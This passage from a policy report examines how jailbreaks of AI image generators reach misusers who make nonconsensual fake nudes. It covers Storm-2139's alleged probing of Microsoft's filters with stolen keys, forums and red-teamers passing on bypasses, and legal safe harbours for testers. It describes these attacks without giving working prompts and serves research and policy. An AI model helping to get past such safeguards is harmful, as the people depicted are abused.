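In the third case, Microsoft sued ten people in December 2024 for using stolen credentials and custom software to break into its Azure OpenAI service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft noticed the abuse in late July and found that the group had collected customers' access keys from public websites. The alleged output included intimate images of celebrities made without their consent,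 according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

The complaint describes the method more specifically than the press coverage of the other two cases does. Hughes, in *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*, quotes Microsoft's allegation that the software and stolen access let the defendants "reverse engineer means of circumventing Microsoft's content and abuse measures". By this account, the group learned by probing the service. Published attacks might have saved it some work, but probing with stolen keys was cheap because someone else paid for every failed attempt.

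These are one party's allegations, and Microsoft did not legally need to find out what the defendants had read. It may know more than it has published. In its amended complaint, Microsoft says it has also identified a defendant in Illinois, and TechTarget reports that suspected members emailed the company's lawyers to blame one another. Those emails, or the defendants' own messages, would be better evidence of where the method came from than anything now public.

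### Schoolchildren and other casual users

Many people who make fake nudes never have to get past a guardrail, because they use "nudify" services built to produce such pictures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of AI incidents involving children, describes how pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial nudify app in 2023 to make nude pictures of their female classmates from ordinary photographs, then shared them in messaging groups. People don't need a specialist forum to find these services either. 404 Media reports that two researchers who looked for them found them most easily through plain web searches.

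The services are also cheap and popular. USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security conference, describes prices as low as six cents and waits of barely 15 seconds. Indicator, which covers online deception, counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025. That figure doesn't measure the number of victims, since one person may visit many times, but few research papers on jailbreaks can have had a comparable readership.

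In July 2026 Google published a survey of internet users in the United States, Australia and Britain. Of those who admitted making nudes with AI, 20% said they had done it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting with the technology, Infobae reports. Infobae doesn't give the sample size or say how many people admitted it, but usually few do. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of over 7,000 people in the same three countries, in which 3.2%, or about 225 people, had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes. If Google's group was no larger, its 20% has a margin of error of at least five percentage points either way. People also tend to understate behaviour they are ashamed of, and calling it a joke is an easy way to excuse it.

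Respondents to Google's survey often shared the pictures by direct message or kept them in private cloud storage, so the pictures are hard to detect and a count of public posts would miss much of what casual users do. The answers that Infobae reports don't cover where people learned to make the pictures, so they don't show whether anyone learned from researchers. Someone who makes a nude as a joke is unlikely to read a conference paper, but may well paste in a prompt from a friend or a news site. Google concluded that mandatory safeguards could deter some of this abuse, which is plausible for people who would give up after one refusal.

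Teenagers' behaviour is consistent with this. A 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI pornography. Among teenagers who had made it or knew someone who had, 63% said it depicted the makers or people they knew. These numbers include pictures that teenagers made of themselves, so they overstate how many had targeted somebody else.

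### Sellers

Someone who sells fake nudes to thousands of customers needs a method that works every day, so a published prompt is a poor choice if the developer can block it overnight. Sellers who run an open-weight model don't need such a prompt, because they control the filters.

*Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), suggests that a small number of linked operators run many nudify sites, with shared hosting and branding. These operators depend more on advertising and payments than on secret techniques. ISD found over 600 identical advertisements for nudify tools aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, although Meta, which owns both platforms, had committed not to allow such advertising. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 tools on Meta's platforms in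 autumn 2025.

Storm-2139 was different because its alleged product depended on OpenAI's image model, so the group had to keep getting past Microsoft's filters. A seller in that position could gain a great deal from a published bypass and pass it on to every customer. But it also has the money and motive to do its own testing, and the complaint suggests that Storm-2139 did. Publication would help the group most if it revealed a weakness the group's own testing had missed.

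### Forum regulars and the people who teach them

Some people put far more effort into making these pictures, and they have left the best written record. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a 4chan community devoted to fake sexual images of real people and 78,308 Reddit posts and comments, all from June to November 2025. On 4chan, 75% of requests for resources were for tools to make pictures independently, such as models and add-on files that teach a model what a particular person looks like.

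Newcomers mostly learn from regulars who post guides, answer questions and help when something goes wrong. Medeiros and colleagues call these regulars educators. Of 172 named users who posted fake images, 71 had first appeared in another role, usually chatting in the threads. Of those 71, 40 had interacted with an educator before posting their first image. This doesn't show that educators led them to post, because the study doesn't report how many people interacted with an educator and never posted an image. Named users also wrote only about 4% of the comments, and the anonymous users who wrote the rest may behave differently.

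Educators could still carry research into misuse, because one of them could read a paper and turn it into a beginner's guide for forum members who don't read papers. There is some evidence that this has happened with research on making images. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, write that perpetrators have used findings and public code from academic papers, citing an earlier study of a deepfake marketplace. This is the clearest support for the view that publication helps attackers, but it concerns papers that offered new abilities, such as better ways of copying a likeness, rather than ways of getting past a guardrail.

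Mink and colleagues also found that researchers and misusers are sometimes the same people. They interviewed 28 makers of AI sexual content in 2025, recruiting mainly from communities that banned nonconsensual images of real people. Three participants said they had made such images anyway. One was a professional red-teamer who had jailbroken DALL·E to depict public figures. He said he posted the results on social media to show that models were less safe than people imagined, but his posts usually contained little beyond the picture and the name of the model. Another participant said that "a shocking amount" of people in these communities were red-teamers, including one who tested Anthropic's Claude and occasionally gave members a working jailbreak for fun.

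Nobody can estimate how common this is from 28 volunteers, and the remark about red-teamers is one member's impression. Still, it shows that an attack can leak without appearing in any paper. A conference that makes authors withhold their prompts has no control over what a paid tester shares in a private chat. A developer or testing firm has some control, because its contract can require confidentiality and ban depicting real people.

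### What a bypass is worth when other tools exist

A published bypass helps a misuser only as far as it improves on the easiest alternative. For the most committed users, that alternative is usually an open-weight model. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from another 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Using commercial detection software, they estimated that two versions of Stable Diffusion produced 42.4% of the fully generated images and that Wan, another open model, produced 66.5% of the videos. They saw people using jailbroken mainstream products "only in a small number of instances".

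This is good evidence that jailbreaks were a minor source of material on that board, but it has limitations. The detector can be used to estimate which model made a picture but not where the model ran, so some of these pictures may come from a nudify site built on an open model, or from a company offering Wan with filters attached. Cui and colleagues also excluded altered photographs, the kind of image Grok produced for X users that January, from this part of the analysis because the software often misclassified them as real. They began collecting data 13 days after X restricted that feature.

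Medeiros and colleagues found that Grok accounted for 12.9% of mentions of specific models on 4chan, slightly ahead of Stable Diffusion at 11.7%. They take this as a sign that jailbroken general-purpose models make up a significant share of activity. That conclusion is too strong, because people may mention Grok to complain about its refusals, and Stable Diffusion needs no jailbreak when run without its filter. The figure does show that forum regulars with free alternatives are still interested in a mainstream product.

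Using a nudify site is cheaper than searching for a new jailbreak. White Circle's software generated about 91 pictures with GPT-Image-2 for each successful prompt. At that rate, the first success would match the price of a nudify site that charges six cents a picture only if each GPT-Image-2 picture cost less than a tenth of a cent. White Circle was also looking for any explicit nudity, which is easier to get than a convincing picture of a particular person. But if somebody publishes a working prompt, others can use it without paying for the search.

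Alternatives are less reassuring when the mainstream product is easier to use. Medeiros and colleagues counted 26,523 requests for images or resources on 4chan and found that only 3.7% received a reply containing one. Their software probably missed some replies, but the gap is so large that many people who wanted such pictures evidently couldn't make them or couldn't be bothered to learn how. A working prompt for an app already on their phones would help them. Hosted products can also be better than what people can run at home. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that in the communities it examined, people made most of the videos by abusing mainstream tools, which needed only a photograph and a short request. Free tools existed but required more skill.

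The makers of sexual text whom Mink and colleagues interviewed could have run open models without restrictions, but preferred to jailbreak commercial chatbots. For images, 16 of the 28 participants built their own systems, often from open models. If commercial image generators pull far enough ahead of open ones, image makers may start jailbreaking them too, and a bypass will be more useful than it is now.

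When Consumer Reports tested voice-cloning services, some asked only for a statement of consent. These services were the voice-cloning equivalent of nudify sites, and a fraudster who could use one had little reason to read about how to defeat a stricter service's consent check. If all the services adopted real checks, published bypasses would become more useful to fraudsters, though only to a limited extent, because they could still use open-weight voice models instead.

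### Tracing a published jailbreak into real use

The closest studies are about text. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tracked jailbreak prompts for chatbots as they spread online. The prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or the chat service Discord and reached prompt-collection websites an average of 23 days later. One group's prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its members asked each other not to post them publicly, where developers might notice them.

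These findings support the view that misusers find their own methods, at least for chatbots. They also show that jailbreakers hide prompts to keep them working, which is the opposite of researchers' reason for secrecy. A researcher who publishes a prompt may therefore be spoiling it for the people already using it. But *Do Anything Now* traces prompts from one posting to another, so it can't show how often people used them or what they made.

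*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) comes closer to examining how people use jailbreaks, but it simulates their behavior. It assumes that novices choose the prompts with the most votes on a public website, and that experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest. Both assumptions are sensible and were useful for testing a jailbreak detector, but they aren't evidence that real users choose prompts this way, or that they use public collections at all.

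No study seems to have followed a published jailbreak of an image generator or voice system into real use, so the effect of publication on misuse remains unmeasured. OpenAI or Google could measure it from their own records. For each attack that outsiders had reported, the developer would count closely similar attempts per million requests, in the eight weeks before the details became public and the eight weeks after. It would do the same for comparable attacks whose details stayed private, using the date of the summary or news story. If P is the rate for attacks published in full and W the rate for those withheld, then:

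effect of publishing the details = (P after − P before) − (W after − W before)

Suppose attempts rise from 2 to 10 per million images for attacks whose details were published, and from 2 to 5 for attacks whose details were withheld. News coverage or chance could explain a rise of 3, which leaves 5 per million to attribute to the published details. At 4 billion images a week, that would be 20,000 extra attempts. If an attack was already common before publication, the people using it then didn't learn it from the paper.

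The comparison would be fair only if the two groups of attacks were alike, but researchers tend to withhold the ones they consider most dangerous. Matching attacks by content type and required skill would help. The developer would also have to exclude other researchers' attempts to reproduce the paper, which could easily account for most of the rise in the first week. It should count attempts and successes separately, because a quick fix could make an attack look harmless while thousands of people were still trying it.

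Account records could show which kinds of misuser responded. Someone who pastes in a prompt twice looks different from someone using stolen keys to make thousands of requests. The records would miss open-weight models and nudify sites, so researchers would also need dated forum posts, like those Medeiros and colleagues collected, to see whether a published attack appeared there and who posted it. A voice-cloning service would need to count attempts to defeat its consent check. A voice assistant's developer would have to compare the sound of requests as well as the words, which means keeping recordings that many users would prefer it to delete.

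## Can outside researchers test and publish lawfully?

An outsider who tests a commercial image generator without permission will usually break its developer's terms of service. The most likely penalty is a closed account, unless the test produces a picture that is illegal to make. Obtaining sexual images of children can be a crime in the United States and the United Kingdom, even if the only aim was to test a guardrail. Reporting in general terms that a guardrail failed carries much less legal risk than making the pictures or publishing the input that got past it.

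### Losing the account

Developers ban jailbreaking to deter misuse, but the bans also apply to people who want to report what they find. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Midjourney. The terms generally prohibited bypassing guardrails and let the company close an account without explanation. The paper found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven.

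"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts over research in the public interest, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies had other reasons. It does describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its authors, whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended without warning or refund after he found that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Such suspensions can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and blocks on payment cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

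A suspension can also end an experiment halfway through, particularly one that needs thousands of image requests, as White Circle's did. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers who fear repercussions may choose safer subjects, such as text instead of more provocative images. They based this on informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they could have missed anyone who was deterred completely.

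### Lawsuits and anti-hacking law

A developer could also sue a tester for breach of contract or under anti-hacking laws. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Violations can lead to criminal charges as well as civil claims.

A tester with a paid account has permission to send prompts, so a hacking claim against them would be harder to prove than Microsoft's claim that Storm-2139 used stolen credentials. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information on a computer don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. A developer might argue that users were never entitled to the outputs its filter is meant to block. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis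 of attacks on AI models is complicated. They also note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

In 2022 the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. Its definition of such research covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and it's unclear whether a prompt that produces a nude picture qualifies. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers.

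Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates a separate risk because it prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it considered one for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including whether they produce biased or sexually explicit content. The office refused the exemption. It recommends one only when most of the evidence favours it (Federal Register, 2024).

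In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she accepted that trustworthy AI was important but thought the problems the petitioners described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that another official, Suzy Wilson, said the decision was not a judgement on the underlying policy.

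This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a copyright exemption wouldn't have given Southen his account back. The office also helped testers by clarifying that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out. But the office's reading doesn't bind the courts, and a tester who combined a jailbreak with somebody else's login, for example, could not rely on it. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

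### Promises not to sue or suspend

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers reduce these risks by making two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. The developer would treat their work as authorised under anti-hacking law, make no Section 1201 claim and waive the terms of service that prohibit such testing. If somebody else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

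The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testing, offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its business. In return, researchers would have to report weaknesses promptly, avoid harming users or violating privacy, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

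Both commitments depend on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide this in their safe harbours, which would let a company withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent review instead. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse of the researchers' accounts, or a company could run an open appeals process afterwards. Approval beforehand suits academics better than journalists, who rarely have such an institution to vouch for them.

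Misusers might pose as researchers to claim protection. Under the proposal, protection would depend on people's conduct, and anyone who broke the law or harmed others would lose it. This would exclude the professional red-teamer who told Mink and colleagues that he had made sexual images of real people without their consent. But the company would still have to find out what he had done, and it may be less likely to if it has stopped suspending accounts that look like his.

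After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Other companies changed their policies less. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large general-purpose models) offered comprehensive protection. IBM (2025) published a safe-harbour policy the same month, but it defined good-faith research as testing for a security flaw or vulnerability, so someone who got a prohibited picture from an IBM system would first have to argue that this was a security flaw or vulnerability.

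HackerOne, the bounty company, tried to close this gap on 20 January 2026 with standard terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. HackerOne (2026) says the terms provide clear authorisation and legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. Help Net Security reports that they supplement the company's 2022 terms for ordinary software. According to CyberScoop, they are meant to protect researchers who study AI safety and unintended outputs as well as security flaws, which should make them more useful to someone testing an image filter.

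The terms bind only the companies that adopt them. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* documentation has one statement for security research and another for AI research, so a tester should check which one a developer uses. Neither could protect a tester from a lawsuit by the person shown in a fake nude, or from criminal prosecution. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments provide their own safe harbours from prosecution.

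### Pictures that are a crime to make

In February 2026 it became an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, according to Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images*. Consumer Reports avoided a similar problem with cloned voices by using an employee as its test subject, and someone testing image generators could do the same with a colleague who agrees. Using an invented adult also avoids the consent problem, although other obscenity laws may still apply.

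There is no such workaround for sexual images of children. In the United States, Section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers computer-generated images of minors in sexually explicit conduct if the images are legally obscene. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that this applies even if no real child exists. Congress added the obscenity requirement after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in 2002. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes constitutional limits on such prosecutions, but a tester can't be sure in advance that a picture will fall outside the law.

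A successful test produces the illegal picture, so the tester may have committed one offence by making it and another by keeping it as evidence. The law has no exception for safety testing. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues that this risk deters companies from testing their own models. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that she wants Congress to create a safe harbour so that companies can test without fear of prosecution. She repeated the call after the Grok scandal, and Newser notes that she drew a comparison with the Justice Department's 2022 policy, which came only after major hacks.

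Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with her about the law but doubts that xAI is very interested in making its model safer. That is a fair point, because a safe harbour would remove a careful company's reason for not testing but wouldn't make a company test if it doesn't care about safety. It might not help outside researchers either, since the proposal is mainly meant for model developers.

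### Britain's authorised testers

Making or possessing AI-generated sexual images of children is already illegal in the United Kingdom, as the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms. The act lets ministers create a defence for testers they authorise. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says that authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

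Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an authorised person could test whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigate whether someone has adapted it to do so. Ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and make it an offence to break the conditions. The defence could also cover adult material, including fake intimate images and extreme pornography. According to a UK government policy paper, an earlier version of the power applied only to tools for making child abuse images.

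Nobody can rely on the defence yet. Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets ministers write regulations, which Parliament must approve, and ministers do not appear to have made any. The government also plans a group of experts to oversee data security, prevent leaks and look after testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson described the power in the House of Lords as a defence for authorised persons. An academic who starts testing without authorisation would therefore still risk prosecution after the scheme opens.

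### Assessing the risk without making images

Organisations can learn something about this risk without producing anything illegal. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, recommends starting with the nature of the offences and considering how someone could use a system's capabilities to commit them. It tells testers to be realistic but stay within the law.

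A developer can also check its training data by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory did this in 2023 with LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to pictures, and had child-protection specialists confirm the matches. A developer can also run its prompt filter with the image model disconnected, so that a failure produces an approved request but no picture. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial service because they can't switch off the image model. The method also doesn't test anything after the prompt filter.

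The Internet Watch Foundation assesses material that is already online. The UK government says it assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. Those assessments can show what offenders are making, but not how often a particular product's guardrails fail.

### What the EU will ban in December

Two new prohibitions under the EU's AI Act will take effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a provider falls under the bans only if such output is the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome.

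That wording could make red-team reports legally important. A published finding that a bypass worked on 40 of 400 prompts, and worked again a month later, would be much stronger evidence that the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible than a single masked picture would be.

The bans cover using such systems as well as selling them, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. This could affect testers, because the AI Act's obligations for users apply to anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Academics, security firms and journalists would all be working professionally.

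The rules only partly provide for research. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the ban on child abuse material is subject to a "without right" defence under national law. The preamble to the 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse explains that this phrase lets member states provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. Because the defence is optional, the same test could be lawful in one country and a crime in another.

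Neither law firm mentions a similar defence for intimate images of adults. The AI Act excludes systems developed solely for scientific research and testing done before a product goes on the market, but neither exclusion clearly helps someone testing a commercial generator that millions of people already use. Explicit consent from the person pictured is a safer basis for a test.

### One bypass, three finders

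Suppose an academic, a security firm and a journalist independently find that the same prompt makes a commercial image generator undress an adult in an uploaded photograph. Each has a paid account but no permission to test it for flaws. Their legal position depends more on what they do next than on their professions.

| Action | United States | United Kingdom (England and Wales) | EU from 2 December 2026 |
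|---|---|---|---|
| Test with a consenting adult | Usually breaks the terms; a hacking claim is possible | Same; the fake-image offence requires lack of consent | Same; outside the ban on intimate images |
| Make a fake nude of someone who hasn't agreed | Federal law punishes publication; some states also punish creation | A crime | Unclear how the ban on use applies to testers; national crimes vary |
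| Publish the failure, date and rate | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Publish the working prompt | Probably protected speech, but may break the terms | Possibly a crime | Depends on national law |
| Test for sexual images of children | Can be a crime | A crime if it produces images; no testing defence yet | Depends on national law |

In the United States, academics have the best chance of protection if the developer is OpenAI, whose safe harbour mentioned academic safety research in 2024. Approval from a university ethics board is good evidence of good faith, but it isn't a defence to the British offence of making a fake intimate image. In the EU, academics can't assume that the exclusions for scientific research cover tests of a product already on sale.

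The security firm's commercial motive adds some risk because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, wilful violations of Section 1201 for commercial advantage can be criminal in the United States. The Copyright Office's view makes criminal liability unlikely for ordinary prompting. HackerOne's terms would help if the developer had adopted them. In Britain and the EU, the firm may test with a consenting employee, but it should also check national computer-misuse law, because it's unclear whether using a forbidden prompt from a valid account counts as unauthorised access.

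American law gives the journalist strong protection for publishing the story, but the terms of service still apply. Safe harbours suit journalism poorly because a newspaper may not want to keep details confidential for 90 days while the developer works on a fix. Instead of making images, the journalist can watch a researcher demonstrate the bypass, as the BBC did with Mindgard. This reduces the risk in all three places, though the researcher still has to test lawfully.

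Publishing the prompt is riskiest in England and Wales, where making or supplying a "generator of purported intimate images" has been an offence since 29 June 2026, with a maximum sentence of three years. The definition in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers anything that facilitates the creation of such images, including programs, services and "information in electronic form". A prompt that reliably produces undressed images of people could arguably qualify if a reasonable person would think that the publisher had supplied it for that use. All three finders could argue that they were trying to prevent crime, which is a defence. Another defence requires them to have taken all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent, which would be hard to prove after posting the prompt publicly. Sending it privately to the developer would be much easier to defend. The authorised-tester scheme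 doesn't currently cover this offence because Parliament left it off the list of crimes eligible for the testing defence, though ministers can add it.
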